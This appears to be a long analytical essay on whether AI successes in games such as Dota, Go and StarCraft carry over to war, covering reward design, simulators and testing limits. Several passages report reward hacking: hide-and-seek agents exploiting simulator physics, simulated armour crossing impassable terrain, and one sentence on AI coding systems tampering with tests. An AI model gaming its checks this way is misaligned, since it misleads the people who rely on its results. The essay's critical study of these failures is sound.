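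Even with this help, surgery may have left OpenAI Five permanently weaker. After the OG match, OpenAI trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule changes, because Rerun also benefited from what the engineers had learned over the previous ten months. Still, Berner and colleagues conclude that the repeatedly altered model levelled off at a weaker standard than a fresh one could reach.

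Experiments on much simpler tasks show a similar drop and recovery. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a test of eleven learning algorithms on a small door-and-key puzzle. After five million steps, the experimenter changed how the puzzle worked. Performance often fell, then recovered as the algorithms learned the new version. A frozen policy's performance would fall in the same way but couldn't recover.

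### Restricted heroes and a bad line-up

OpenAI also kept the rules manageable by using only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. With five heroes to a team, those 17 allow 6,188 teams, while the full set allows about 167.5 million. The pool had 18 heroes until OpenAI removed Lich after an update significantly changed his abilities.

The engineers tried to expand the pool by training with up to 25 heroes for several weeks. The system reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes, which was not good enough for a match against professionals, and OpenAI had not worked out why progress was so slow. In a separate small-scale test, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. Adding heroes might therefore have mostly required extra training, though early progress doesn't guarantee professional-level play later.

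In August 2018, OpenAI Five played an exhibition against a team of strong players, most of whom had played professionally. It won the first two games after choosing its own heroes. For the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad team of heroes for it. Before that game began, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9% (OpenAI, 2018). The estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the system lost after nearly 36 minutes.

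This game is weaker evidence of brittleness than Scharre suggests. The audience hadn't changed any rules, and the network's forecast was correct. A bad lineup of heroes is likely to lose no matter who plays it, and no human team played the same lineup against the same opponents for comparison. The game does show how much the earlier wins depended on the choice of heroes. In war, the enemy often influences where a fight starts and with what forces.

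OpenAI Five lost at Dota's world championship later that month. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), a third party had supplied the line-ups, but the opponents were also much stronger and OpenAI had just dropped an important restriction. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell from the losses how much any one change mattered.

The dropped restriction gave each hero in the exhibition its own courier, a unit that delivers items, and made the couriers impossible to kill. Normally a team shares one courier, and it can die. The extra couriers kept bringing healing items, so wounded heroes could keep attacking when they would usually have had to retreat. OpenAI says this led the system to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle".

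Scharre's evidence that AI is aggressive includes the constant pressure OpenAI Five put on human players. At least some of that pressure came from the rule about couriers. Later versions still relied heavily on large group fights after that rule was gone, so it didn't cause all of the pressure. But someone who had seen only the August exhibition could easily have mistaken an effect of the couriers for a general trait of AI.

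### An optimal policy for the wrong game

A new move can defeat a previously perfect policy. In a simple example, an attacker flies drones by radio on band A or band B. A defender can jam one band at a time, and a mission succeeds if the defender is not jamming its band.

If the defender jams band A 60% of the time, the attacker can always use band B and succeed in 60% of missions. The defender does better by choosing at random, half and half. Let *p* be the attacker's chance of using band A and *q* the defender's chance of jamming it. The share of missions that succeed is:

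p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

When *q* is one half, this equals one half for every value of *p*, so the attacker can do no better than 50%, however long it studies the defender. The same reasoning applies to the attacker, so mixing 50/50 is optimal for both sides.

In game theory terms, the defender's policy has zero exploitability. Exploitability is how much a policy loses, compared with ideal play, to an opponent that has learned the best response to it. The policy of jamming band A 60% of the time had an exploitability of ten percentage points, because it let the attacker raise its success rate from 50% to 60%.

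Now the attacker brings in a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which the defender can't jam, and every mission succeeds. The defender's policy is still the best possible one for the two-band game. The mathematics behind it is still correct, but it only guarantees that no choice between A and B can beat the policy, and the new drone uses neither band.

Jamming either band is now useless, so retraining the defender would not help and it needs new equipment. Suppose it gets nets that stop cable drones but not radio drones, and that it can use only one of its three measures on each mission. Its best policy is to use each measure a third of the time, which lets two-thirds of missions through. A computer could work out this policy almost instantly, but only after somebody had noticed the new drones, built the nets and added both to the simulation.

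Retraining helps more if the moves stay the same and only their effects change. If jamming band B in the original game worked only half the time, an attacker who always used band B would succeed in 75% of missions against a defender who still jammed each band half the time. A retrained defender would jam band B two-thirds of the time and hold the attacker to 67%. Many of Dota's updates contained changes like this, along with new items and abilities. OpenAI could add those to its training games, but an army facing an unfamiliar weapon first has to find out what the weapon is.

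### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine includes a real version of this contest. Both sides use large numbers of drones, and most were remotely piloted when Scharre visited in 2024. A remotely piloted drone is useless without its link to the operator, so both sides jammed the links heavily and lost many drones, as Scharre explained in the September 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*.

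One answer was to automate the end of the flight. Scharre watched a Ukrainian developer demonstrate this at a test range. The pilot locked the drone onto a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew itself into the target. Jamming the link by then would not have stopped it. The drone picked out a patch of pixels in the camera image and steered to keep it in the centre, which required no sophisticated machine learning.

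A person had selected this drone's target, so it was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Scharre thought weapons that also chose their own targets might be only months away. A Ukrainian company claimed to have already used one in combat, but nobody had independently confirmed it.

Fibre-optic control is another answer to jamming. The operator's commands travel along a thin cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. By 2025 both armies were flying such drones. The cable can snag and limits the drone's range, but a defender has to stop the drone physically, for instance with netting over a road. A drone that steers itself to its target by following a patch of pixels might instead lose its target when smoke or anything else hides the patch.

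These developments don't reliably show how long any one measure kept its advantage, because Scharre saw a demonstration, which can come long before widespread use, and a countermeasure may work on one part of the front before it reaches another. They do show that jamming was never a game with fixed rules and two frequency bands. The attackers' two responses changed what jamming could achieve, and more training at choosing frequencies would not have prepared a defender for either.

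People invented the fibre-optic drone, which is controlled through a cable. Self-play in a simulation that included only radio control couldn't have done so, because a system can find surprising ways to use the moves in its simulation but can't use equipment that the simulation doesn't contain. The exploits that emerged in StarCraft and Dota are therefore weak evidence about surprises that come from new equipment, which may be one of the most important kinds in war.

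### Would a more realistic game solve the problem?

One reply is to train on games that are closer to war. In *AI and Wargaming* (2020), written for the UK Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Goodman, Risi and Lucas compared popular AI test games with wargames, including the commercial games *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations* and *Flashpoint Campaigns*. They judged StarCraft and Dota to be much more like the wargames than Go is.

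| Feature | Go and chess | StarCraft II and Dota 2 | The two commercial wargames |
|---|---|---|---|
| What players can see | The whole board | Only areas near their own units | Only areas near their own units |
| Role of chance | None | Random damage | Random damage and random chances of spotting the enemy |
| Starting situation | Always the same | Varies | Varies |
| Result | Win, loss or draw | Win or loss | A scale of victory points |

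The wargames still leave out some of what makes command difficult. In all of these games, a player immediately sees whatever their units see. A real commander depends on reports, and a unit under fire may send only a rough guess at what is shooting at it. Goodman and colleagues expect future computer wargames to include this restriction.

Their main comparison covers 14 features, but not whether the rules can change during play. That is reasonable for a study of computer wargames, where the software determines what happens and people have to rewrite it to allow anything new. In a wargame with a human umpire, a player could propose a fibre-optic drone and the umpire could decide whether it works. But an umpire can't judge millions of training games. Making the game more realistic would usefully prepare a policy for more of what armies already do, but it still wouldn't prepare the policy for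 the next new weapon.

The number of possible states is probably not the main problem for AI in war. Mind Matters' *Why AI Can't Win Wars As If Wars Were Chess Games* argues that AI succeeds at board games because they have a finite number of clearly defined states, while strategy in war has endless ambiguous ones. StarCraft also has practically endless states, but Goodman and colleagues point out that small changes in such games usually have small effects. If a tank is one metre further left, the same response will probably still work, so a policy can handle new positions by treating them like similar ones.

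There are exceptions, such as an infantry company that steps out of a wood into the enemy's view. A policy can learn about these if they occur in training. A new kind of weapon is harder to handle because the policy's training may not include a case similar enough to guide the response.

### Physics does not change

Wars do have some fixed rules, because drones and missiles have to obey the laws of physics. A policy that learns to fly in an accurate simulator can learn something true about real flight. In late 2022, the US defence research agency DARPA tested AI agents on a real F-16 fighter, following earlier work in simulators. OpenAI likewise trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation, and it could then turn a real block in its fingers. (Simulators contain errors too, and a policy may learn to depend on them.)

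This is a good reason to expect skills such as steering and aiming to carry over to war, but it is less helpful for predicting what an enemy will do. The fibre-optic drone and the jammers it evaded obey the same physics. Physics permits far more weapons than any army has built, and a policy trained against existing weapons learns about them as well as about physics. If the enemy replaces those weapons, the policy's knowledge of which targets are dangerous may no longer be correct, even though its knowledge of gravity still is.

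### MuZero learned without being told the rules

DeepMind's MuZero looks like a more direct counterexample. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced it as a successor to AlphaZero that had to learn to predict the consequences of a move instead of relying on the rules.

MuZero turns an observation, such as an image of the board, into internal numbers called a hidden state. To look ahead, it predicts how a move would change the hidden state, and then what would be good to play from there. The hidden state only has to lead to accurate predictions of the things that matter for planning, so it doesn't have to describe the board in a way that people would recognise. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, and set new records on a collection of Atari video games.

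MuZero learned how Go works by playing it, so designers don't have to give a system the rules. This is important for war, where nobody could write down all the rules. But the games MuZero learned from had fixed rules that a computer enforced every time, and after learning Go, it played Go under the same rules.

If MuZero learned the two-band jamming game, it would discover without being told that jamming a band stops the drones on it, but it would learn nothing about fibre-optic drones, because the game has none. If they appeared later and it kept training, it could learn about them without a programmer writing the new rule, which would be an advantage. In combat, though, it would have to learn from drones that got through.

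### Training on varied simulations

Designers can also vary the simulation so that a policy doesn't come to depend on its details. OpenAI did this with Dota by randomly changing heroes' starting gold, speed, armour and other qualities, altering the items they bought and picking the teams at random. Berner and colleagues considered this variety necessary to prepare the system for the many different ways people play. At one stage they also randomly assigned heroes to parts of the map, but this showed little benefit in a later test.

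In the jamming example, a designer could vary how well the jammers work from one training game to the next. The defender might then learn to notice when a jammer is weak and compensate for it. The designer could also include a drone that is immune to jamming, without knowing how such a drone would work. That might teach the defender to switch to guns or nets, if it has them, when jamming keeps failing.

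This seems to me the strongest technical reply, because a defender can prepare for a general kind of failure without predicting the exact weapon. But somebody still has to think of that kind of failure. Preparing for it may also weaken the defense against known drones, because guns and crews kept ready for unknown ones are not available for them.

### Tasks with nearly fixed rules

Some military tasks come much closer to a game. When a missile is a few kilometres from a ship, the defending gun's only task is to shoot it down within seconds. The missile can turn only so sharply, and neither side can introduce new equipment before the engagement ends. Even Mind Matters accepts that computers can optimise narrow tactical problems, such as the best search pattern for an enemy submarine.

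For tasks like these, results from games are much better evidence. A policy trained to intercept known missiles has a reasonable chance of working against them, and fast reactions help for the same reason they did in Dota. The rules stay fixed during an engagement, but the gun may be in service for decades. In that time an enemy can build missiles that fly faster, weave or release decoys, or it can attack the ship with something else.

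How far defenders can rely on such a weapon's training therefore depends on how often the enemy changes its equipment and how quickly they can notice and respond. OpenAI had eight days to prepare for its last version of Dota, and it could already run the new game on its own computers. A navy's guns would keep using a policy trained for the old missiles until the navy had detected the new missile, learned how it behaves, built it into a simulation, retrained and tested the policy, and sent the update to its ships.

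## Games define what counts as winning

The rules of Go define who wins as well as which moves are legal. To give AlphaZero a goal, DeepMind only had to turn each game's result into a number. Nobody had to decide how much a corner of the board was worth, or whether a safe, narrow win was better than a risky attempt at a big one.

Training responds only to the reward, so a high score counts the same whether it came from good play or from a mistake in how the designers wrote the reward. Two games that earn the same reward count as equally good in training, even if a spectator would call one brilliant and the other disgraceful.

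A reward that comes only at the end of a long game is hard to learn from, so designers often add points for useful things along the way, which is called reward shaping. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that such points tend to encourage unintended behaviour. Shaping can also keep a system from finding the best policy, because the designer has already decided part of the solution. An alternative is to start the system on an easy version of the task and gradually make it harder.

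### How OpenAI Five earned its points

OpenAI's team drew up its rewards for Dota 2 at the start of the project, using what its members knew about the game. Berner and colleagues list about twenty events that earned or cost points, including these:

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
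| Losing the team's courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |

The penalty for killing an enemy offsets some of the points a kill earns through the large amount of gold and experience it brings, because the designers thought the total was too high. Read alone, the penalty looks like a mistake, so it is hard to tell what a reward encourages from one line of it.

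The designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so although a barracks was nominally worth more than victory, destroying one after half an hour earned only about 1.3 points. They did this because heroes become much more powerful late in the game. Without the reduction, heroes would earn most of their points then, and training would neglect the opening.

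The designers also had to decide how much of their points teammates should share. Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing. If the heroes share everything, each gets 1 point. If they share 30% of what they earn, the first hero gets 3.8 and the others get 0.3 each. OpenAI began with little sharing, which made it easier for each hero to learn basic fighting skills, and increased it later because only the team's result mattered in the end.

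In a small-scale test, OpenAI removed all the intermediate points and rewarded only the final result. The system learned much more slowly and played the opening badly, but it learned to coordinate fights later in the game and reached a skill rating of 155. On the same scale, random play rates 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat OG 254. The intermediate points therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for competent play.

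OpenAI's engineers could set these points by informed guesswork because they could check them against the system's wins and losses. An army that invents points for a simulated battle can check whether they lead to more simulated wins, but people chose the definition of a win as well as the points.

### Losing nine vehicles for ten points

Suppose an army trains a system to command a group of vehicles. It gives the system 10 points for capturing a hill and takes away 1 point for each vehicle lost. An attack that captures the hill and loses nine vehicles scores 1, while staying put scores 0. The system will learn to attack, even if its commander thinks the hill is worth two vehicles at most.

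The system wouldn't waste vehicles, because a plan that captured the hill with two losses would score 8. It would accept nine losses only if it found no way to take the hill with fewer. If the attack had only a 50% chance of success, the hill would be worth 5 points on average, and the system would accept up to four losses.

The army could raise the penalty to 4 points per vehicle. The system would then accept two losses but not three, which matches the commander's view. But the next hill might protect the retreat of a whole brigade, or the vehicles might be the army's last reserve. The right penalty would differ each time, and somebody would have to work it out before the system acted.

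The score also leaves out the village on the hillside. Anything left out has no effect on the system's reward, so the system would destroy the whole village if that saved one vehicle, even without any hostility towards the villagers.

An enemy could also exploit a bad scoring rule. Suppose an air-defence system has 20 interceptor missiles and earns a point for each drone it destroys, with no deduction for missiles used. If the enemy sends 20 cheap decoy drones, the defender earns 20 points but has no missiles left when the armed drones arrive. In self-play, the opponent's reward is usually the exact opposite of the system's own, so the attacker would learn not to send decoys that gave the defender points. A real enemy has its own aims and would send them anyway if they helped the armed drones get through.

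### Hide-and-seek

Even a simple reward can lead to exploits. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 at each step if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything directly for using the boxes or ramps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

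The two sides developed six strategies in turn:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked the boxes in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push ramps against the shelters and climb in.
4. Some 10 million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there before the seekers could move.
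5. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing.
6. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building a shelter.

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked up the ramps. Box surfing surprised them, according to Quanta Magazine. It worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent holding on to the box beneath it could therefore move itself and the box together, which a person standing on a real crate can't do.

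Packt Hub reports that hiders also abused the simulated contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers could launch themselves into the air by running at a ramp from the right angle. A few hiders picked up a box and kept running. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight but not for staying in the play area, so Baker and colleagues added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it.

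Box surfing would be useless to a real robot because it depends on faulty physics. The endless running exploited the scoring, and a similar problem could easily arise in the real world. For example, a patrol drone rewarded for avoiding detection could score well by leaving the area it was supposed to patrol.

### Simulated battles at the US Army Research Laboratory

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory found both kinds of problem when they trained systems to command simulated forces. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how they modified StarCraft II to represent a brigade attacking across a wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points. They replaced the game's units with tanks, infantry and artillery, and adjusted weapon ranges and speeds. The system earned 10 points for crossing the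 wadi and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for retreating across the wadi and 10 for each of its own units destroyed.

They also ran the attack in OpSim, a military planning simulator. The system lost 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed and gained 1 for each enemy unit destroyed. At every step, it also lost 0.01 points for each kilometre between it and its goal. Staying ten kilometres from the goal for ten steps therefore lowered the score as much as losing a unit. Any score that combines speed and losses has to set some rate of exchange between them, and a commander might think this one is terrible.

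In early experiments, the researchers found armoured units crossing terrain that was supposed to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues warn that such exploits often go unnoticed during training, and that people find them only by carefully studying how the trained system behaves. The score rises whether the system has found a good route or a fault in the map. Goecks and colleagues suggest using these exploits to find faults in simulators.

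They also found policies that sacrificed units when this led to a higher final score, which a human commander might not accept. They responded by penalising losses, but say this penalty is difficult to balance against the other goals.

Their test results are more reassuring. After 212,000 training battles, the OpSim system lost about 0.4 units per battle on average, compared with about 4 for a program that military experts had written using army doctrine. It also destroyed more enemy units, 8.4 compared with 5.4. It did this by fighting with its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and keeping weaker units out of the way. In the StarCraft version, the trained system also lost fewer units than a human player did. So a system trained on points won't necessarily be reckless with its forces, since in these tests it was careful with units whose loss reduced its score.

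AI systems also pursue scores outside games and simulated battles. When writing software, they have sometimes tampered with the tests that check their code instead of fixing the code.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

Scharre's example of an AI pilot taking forbidden shots comes from the AlphaDogfight trials, a contest DARPA organised in 2019 and 2020. DARPA wanted to know whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, as preparation for a larger programme on air combat. Eight teams took part, ranging from major defence contractors to a four-person firm. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, in which F-16s fought one against one with guns only.

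In the first two rounds, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought the laboratory's programs, which ranged from a "zombie" that flew in a straight line to an agent trained through self-play. The teams' agents fought one another in May 2020. The final took place online over three days that August. The teams' agents fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and one another in a round robin on the second. The top four then played a knockout. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4.

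Heron's agent then faced a human F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual-reality headset. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The agent won all five fights, which started from neutral positions at different altitudes.

Heron won most of these fights at the merge, the moment when two fighters first meet and pass each other. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight. The Next Web (2020) reports that he turned as hard as 9 g and dived to 13,000 feet, and that for a few seconds Heron couldn't aim its gun low enough to shoot. Then Heron got behind him and shot him down.

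The pilot lost the match 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports five straight defeats, and DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, give the same score. Scharre gives the score as 15–0 but doesn't explain the figure, which may count something other than complete fights or may be wrong.

The agents received exact information about both aircraft, including the opponent's position. Pilots in real combat never have this, because they depend on their eyes and on sensors that can lose track of the enemy (Aviation Today, 2020). The organisers tried to give Banger similar information by showing the enemy's distance, relative altitude and closing speed in his headset. He still had to read and interpret the display, while the agent received the numbers directly. Pilots also don't usually train in virtual reality, according to the Georgia Tech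 Research Institute (GTRI), which entered one of the losing teams.

### Did Heron's agent discover a tactic?

Heron's agent was very good at shooting while flying straight at its opponent. Air Force training rules tell pilots not to pass within 500 feet of another aircraft and limit the angle of gun attacks (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*). Two fighters flying toward each other at 500 miles an hour each would close a 500-foot gap in about a third of a second. The agent didn't have to follow these rules. Banger followed them at first, then changed his flying in later rounds as he tried to learn how the agent fought.

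Nobody programmed the agent to take these shots, and both Scharre and GTRI say it learned them by itself. Heron's vice president told Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the company used a relatively simple reward and a great deal of training, equivalent to 31 years of flying. Pilots already knew that head-on shots were possible, or there would have been no reason to restrict them. The new development was a machine that could aim well enough to win with them, at least when it knew exactly where the target was.

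Whether such a shot makes sense depends on the penalty for a collision. Suppose a head-on pass destroys the enemy 90% of the time and ends in a collision the other 10%. If a win adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 1, the pass scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, and training will encourage it. If a collision subtracts 20 points, the average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and training will discourage it.

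DeMay and colleagues don't say how the simulator scored collisions, so it isn't clear how much reason Heron's agent had to avoid them. But nobody died in a simulated collision, and the agent could lose only any points the designers chose to deduct.

The way gunfire was scored may also have helped Heron. An aircraft did damage for as long as its opponent stayed within a one-degree-wide cone in front of its gun. Aviation Week's *DARPA* quotes a Heron engineer who said that in many of the fights with Lockheed Martin, both aircraft were hitting each other with gunfire as they met head-on, and Heron won by keeping its aim for a fraction of a second longer. The less damaged aircraft won in the simulator, but in a real fight both might have crashed, and a score that recorded only the winner would not show that.

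DARPA's programme manager, Daniel Javorsek, had noticed some peculiar behaviour in the fights and said the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", in remarks quoted by The Next Web.

The tactic beat both a rival AI and a human, so it probably didn't depend on a quirk of one opponent. The agent's accuracy was a real skill within the simulator, but its tendency to fly straight at the enemy may have depended a lot on what the simulator left out. Researchers could test this by making the opponent's position uncertain, penalizing collisions more heavily, and seeing whether the agent still learned to attack head-on. DARPA has since flown AI-controlled fighters, but the 2020 results come only from the simulator.

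The tactic might make sense for a real drone even if it would be reckless for a pilot. The training rules exist to protect people, and an air force might risk a cheap drone to destroy an expensive fighter. But someone in the air force would have to decide how much the drone is worth, and that can't be worked out from the agent's five wins.

### Military aims are hard to score

Choosing a score is harder in war because people on the same side often disagree about what they want. An air force may want to destroy a bridge that the army hopes to cross next week. The government may want to leave it standing because it hopes to negotiate. A reward function must assign a number to the bridge, so the designers have to adopt one of these views or invent a compromise that nobody has agreed to.

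Aims also change during a war. In Korea, the United Nations side first fought to repel the North's invasion, then tried to unify the country, and finally settled for a ceasefire near the old border. An AI system that was trained for one of these aims and had stopped learning would keep pursuing it after the government had changed it. Retraining the system would take thousands of simulated battles, while officers can simply be told the new aim, though they can misunderstand it.

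The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no agreed formula for what is excessive, and the answer depends on what the attacker could know at the time. Other rules are absolute, such as the ban on attacking soldiers who have surrendered. If the designers turn that ban into a penalty of 100 points, the system will break it whenever doing so earns more than 100 points.

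Designers can avoid this by removing forbidden actions instead of penalising them, which is a better way to represent an absolute rule. OpenAI did something similar in Dota, where simple filters blocked actions that weren't available at the time, such as using an ability that hadn't recharged. But the game's software tracked exactly which abilities had recharged, while a weapon would have to judge from its sensor data whether a soldier was surrendering, and the filter would fail whenever that judgment was wrong.

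### Missile interception

Some military tasks do have a clear measure of success. If a missile is heading for a ship, the defending gun either destroys it in time or doesn't, and every officer on board wants it destroyed. A designer could reward the gun's control system for each missile destroyed without settling any argument about what the war is for.

But the measure is clear only once someone knows that the object is a missile. A gun rewarded only for destroying missiles would learn to fire at anything that might be one, including a friendly aircraft. The designers therefore have to decide how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile, *L* the cost of failing to shoot at a missile and *F* the cost of shooting at something friendly. If every shot hits, the gun should fire when:

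*pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*

If shooting at a friendly aircraft and failing to shoot at a hostile one are equally bad, the system should fire when *p*, the probability that the aircraft is hostile, is above 50%. If shooting at a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad, it should fire only when *p* is above 90%. A navy might choose the 50% threshold in wartime and one much higher than 90% in peacetime near a busy airport.

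Existing ship guns deal with this partly by letting the crew decide when to switch the gun to automatic. The crew does so when it expects missiles and no friendly aircraft are nearby, so the gun itself can work with a simple measure. This depends on people having time to judge the situation beforehand. If an autonomous weapon has to search a large area for hours, with civilians and friendly forces moving through it, the crew can't settle all of these questions before switching it on, so the score has to cover much more.

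## Games can be replayed millions of times

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. Each game started from the same position, and losing one used only a little electricity. An army can't replay a battle this way, even if everyone in it agrees on what counts as winning.

Replay gives game developers a large volume of experience, the ability to restart from the same position, and a complete record of what both sides did. An army may have one of these without the others. For example, a war can produce thousands of hours of video, but no one can go back and try a different move.

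### Volume, restarts and records

Suppose one side trains a drone in a simulator to get past the other side's interceptor drones. If the drone brakes hard just as an interceptor starts to turn, the interceptor overshoots and loses sight of it. At first the drone does this only by accident, in one encounter out of 10,000.

Running millions of simulated encounters makes the accident common enough to learn from. In 10 million encounters, it happens about 1,000 times. Training needs this repetition because one success could be luck. Suppose the drone normally gets through half the time and braking raises this to 60%. Six successes in ten attempts would be weak evidence that braking helps, since a drone without the trick would do at least that well more than a third of the time. But 600 successes in 1,000 attempts would almost never happen by luck. After the defenders retrain the interceptor,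 they also need many more encounters to check that the trick has stopped working and that the interceptor can still stop ordinary drones.

Restarts make the search much faster. Suppose an interceptor begins the right kind of turn in one encounter out of 1,000, and the drone happens to brake in a tenth of those. Developers who save the moment when the turn begins and restart from it will see the trick about once in ten attempts instead of once in 10,000. AlphaZero's search used the same advantage before every move. Restarts also help developers find the cause, because they can widen the interceptor's camera view and keep everything else the same, including the wind. If the trick then fails, they know that the narrow view was the weakness and that widening it is a repair.

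A complete record of each game helps developers notice and fix a trick the drone has learned. The drone itself needs only its observations, actions and score to learn. The simulator stores where each aircraft was, what its camera showed and what its policy chose, so developers can see that the interceptor lost the drone because the drone left the camera's view, not because the interceptor was too slow. In self-play, developers also have both policies, so they can check what the interceptor would have done in a situation that never came up.

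### What 200 live trials can show

Now suppose the army tests the interceptor with real aircraft and can afford 200 encounters. If the trick turns up by accident once in 10,000 encounters, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

So there is a 98% chance that the testers never see it. They would need about 30,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

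If the interceptor stops the drone in all 200 trials, that record rules out only failure rates above roughly 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An interceptor that fails in 1.5% of encounters would still get through 200 trials without a failure about 5% of the time, because 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. In a raid by 1,000 drones, a 1.5% failure rate would let about 15 through.

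This calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the trials resemble the encounters the interceptor will face in war. The trick is rare in testing because the drone performs it by accident, but an enemy that has discovered it will use it deliberately every time. To discover it, the enemy would first need a good enough model of the interceptor.

Testers can improve their odds of finding a weakness by choosing difficult situations instead of random ones. If someone suspects that hard braking is a problem, 200 trials are plenty to find out. But this only works for weaknesses that someone already suspects, which excludes emergent exploits.

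### What combat records leave out

Real fighting also leaves records, such as radar tracks, videos, radio logs and written reports, but these contain much less information than the record of a game.

Records of real encounters don't include the enemy's code or intentions. A radar track may show that an enemy drone turned away from an interceptor, but not why. The drone may have detected the interceptor, run low on battery or tried to lure the interceptor somewhere else, and each explanation calls for a different response. A game developer could look up the reason, or at least rerun the drone's policy without the interceptor and see whether the drone still turned.

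Records also omit whatever the sensors missed. Suppose 1,000 drones attack, and the defender detects 600 and shoots down 540 of them. Its radar records show a success rate of 90%, but it stopped only 54% of the attack. Some of the 400 undetected drones will leave craters to count, but a reconnaissance drone that photographs a position and flies home may leave no trace. A policy trained on these records would learn nothing about the routes the undetected drones took, although those are the routes the enemy has most reason to use again.

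Records of a real war don't show what would have happened if one side had acted differently. Suppose a commander switches on a jammer only during heavy attacks. More drones may get through when the jammer is on because more are attacking, and a policy trained on these records could learn to avoid jamming, as if it helped the enemy. In a simulator, developers can run the same attack with and without the jammer. Analysts of a real war can partly correct for the problem by comparing attacks of similar size. Choosing at random when to jam could give them better evidence, but a commander under attack will not want to switch off a jammer to collect it.

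### The German Army's simulated battles

An army can't fight millions of real battles, but it can simulate them. German researchers have done this with methods adapted from AlphaStar. Thomas Doll, a German Army officer, and his colleagues presented their simulator, ReLeGSim, in 2021. It simulates ground combat by a battalion, in which the attacker tries to capture an area and the defender to hold it. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version.

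The policy's network takes in an image of the terrain, tables of units and general information about the battle, and it has a memory of earlier steps. It chooses one of its units, then an action such as moving or requesting fire support, and then the details, such as where to move. Training started with one attacker and no defenders and became harder over 14 levels, up to seven units on each side.

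This took 12 days on one graphics card and 60 processors. AlphaZero's training games ran on 5,000 specialised chips, so the German result is weak evidence of what the same methods could do with far more computing power. But it does suggest how slowly a team with ordinary equipment accumulates games, even when the battles have at most 14 units.

To test battle plans, the researchers first gave the system points for staying close to a plan's route and took points away for leaving it. The reward code grew to more than 200 lines, and the system still pursued a higher score at the expense of the plan. They then blocked every action that departed from the plan, which worked much better. Officers can now run a plan many times with different starting conditions and see on a map where units tend to fight and die. If the plan has a weak point, they can change it and run it again.

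This is a sensible use of replay, but blocking actions makes the system less likely to find an exploit. Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that it can keep the system from discovering better strategies, for example when a unit could avoid a threat by briefly leaving its route. They also say that the system's ability to cope with unseen settings needs further work. Their reported success rates come from the simulator, so they show that the system learned to fight simulated battles, but not whether its tactics would work in real ones.

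### Can reinforcement learning handle larger battles?

Scotty Black, a US Marine Corps officer, and Christian Darken, a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, have spent several years trying to get trained AI agents to work in larger combat simulations. They explain that the number of possible situations grows very quickly as a battle gains units and territory (Black and Darken, 2024). Agents that learn well in small battles have struggled in larger ones.

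Their proposed solution copies a military chain of command. A commander agent guides several managers, each of which directs three to five units. The commander sees a coarse summary of the whole map, while each unit sees its own surroundings in detail. The aim was to limit training to a few days on a computer available to the US military. In his doctoral dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) reports that some parts of this design improved performance when he tested them separately, but initial tests of the full hierarchy did not show an improvement.

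In December 2025, Black and Darken published a simpler design in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*. They write that reinforcement learning in complex combat simulations for wargaming "has yet to surpass the performance of human or hard-coded agents". Their experiment used Atlatl, a deliberately simple simulation in which two sides take turns moving units on a board of hexagons. The board was ten by ten, and each side had six or nine units and scored points for damaging enemy units and holding towns.

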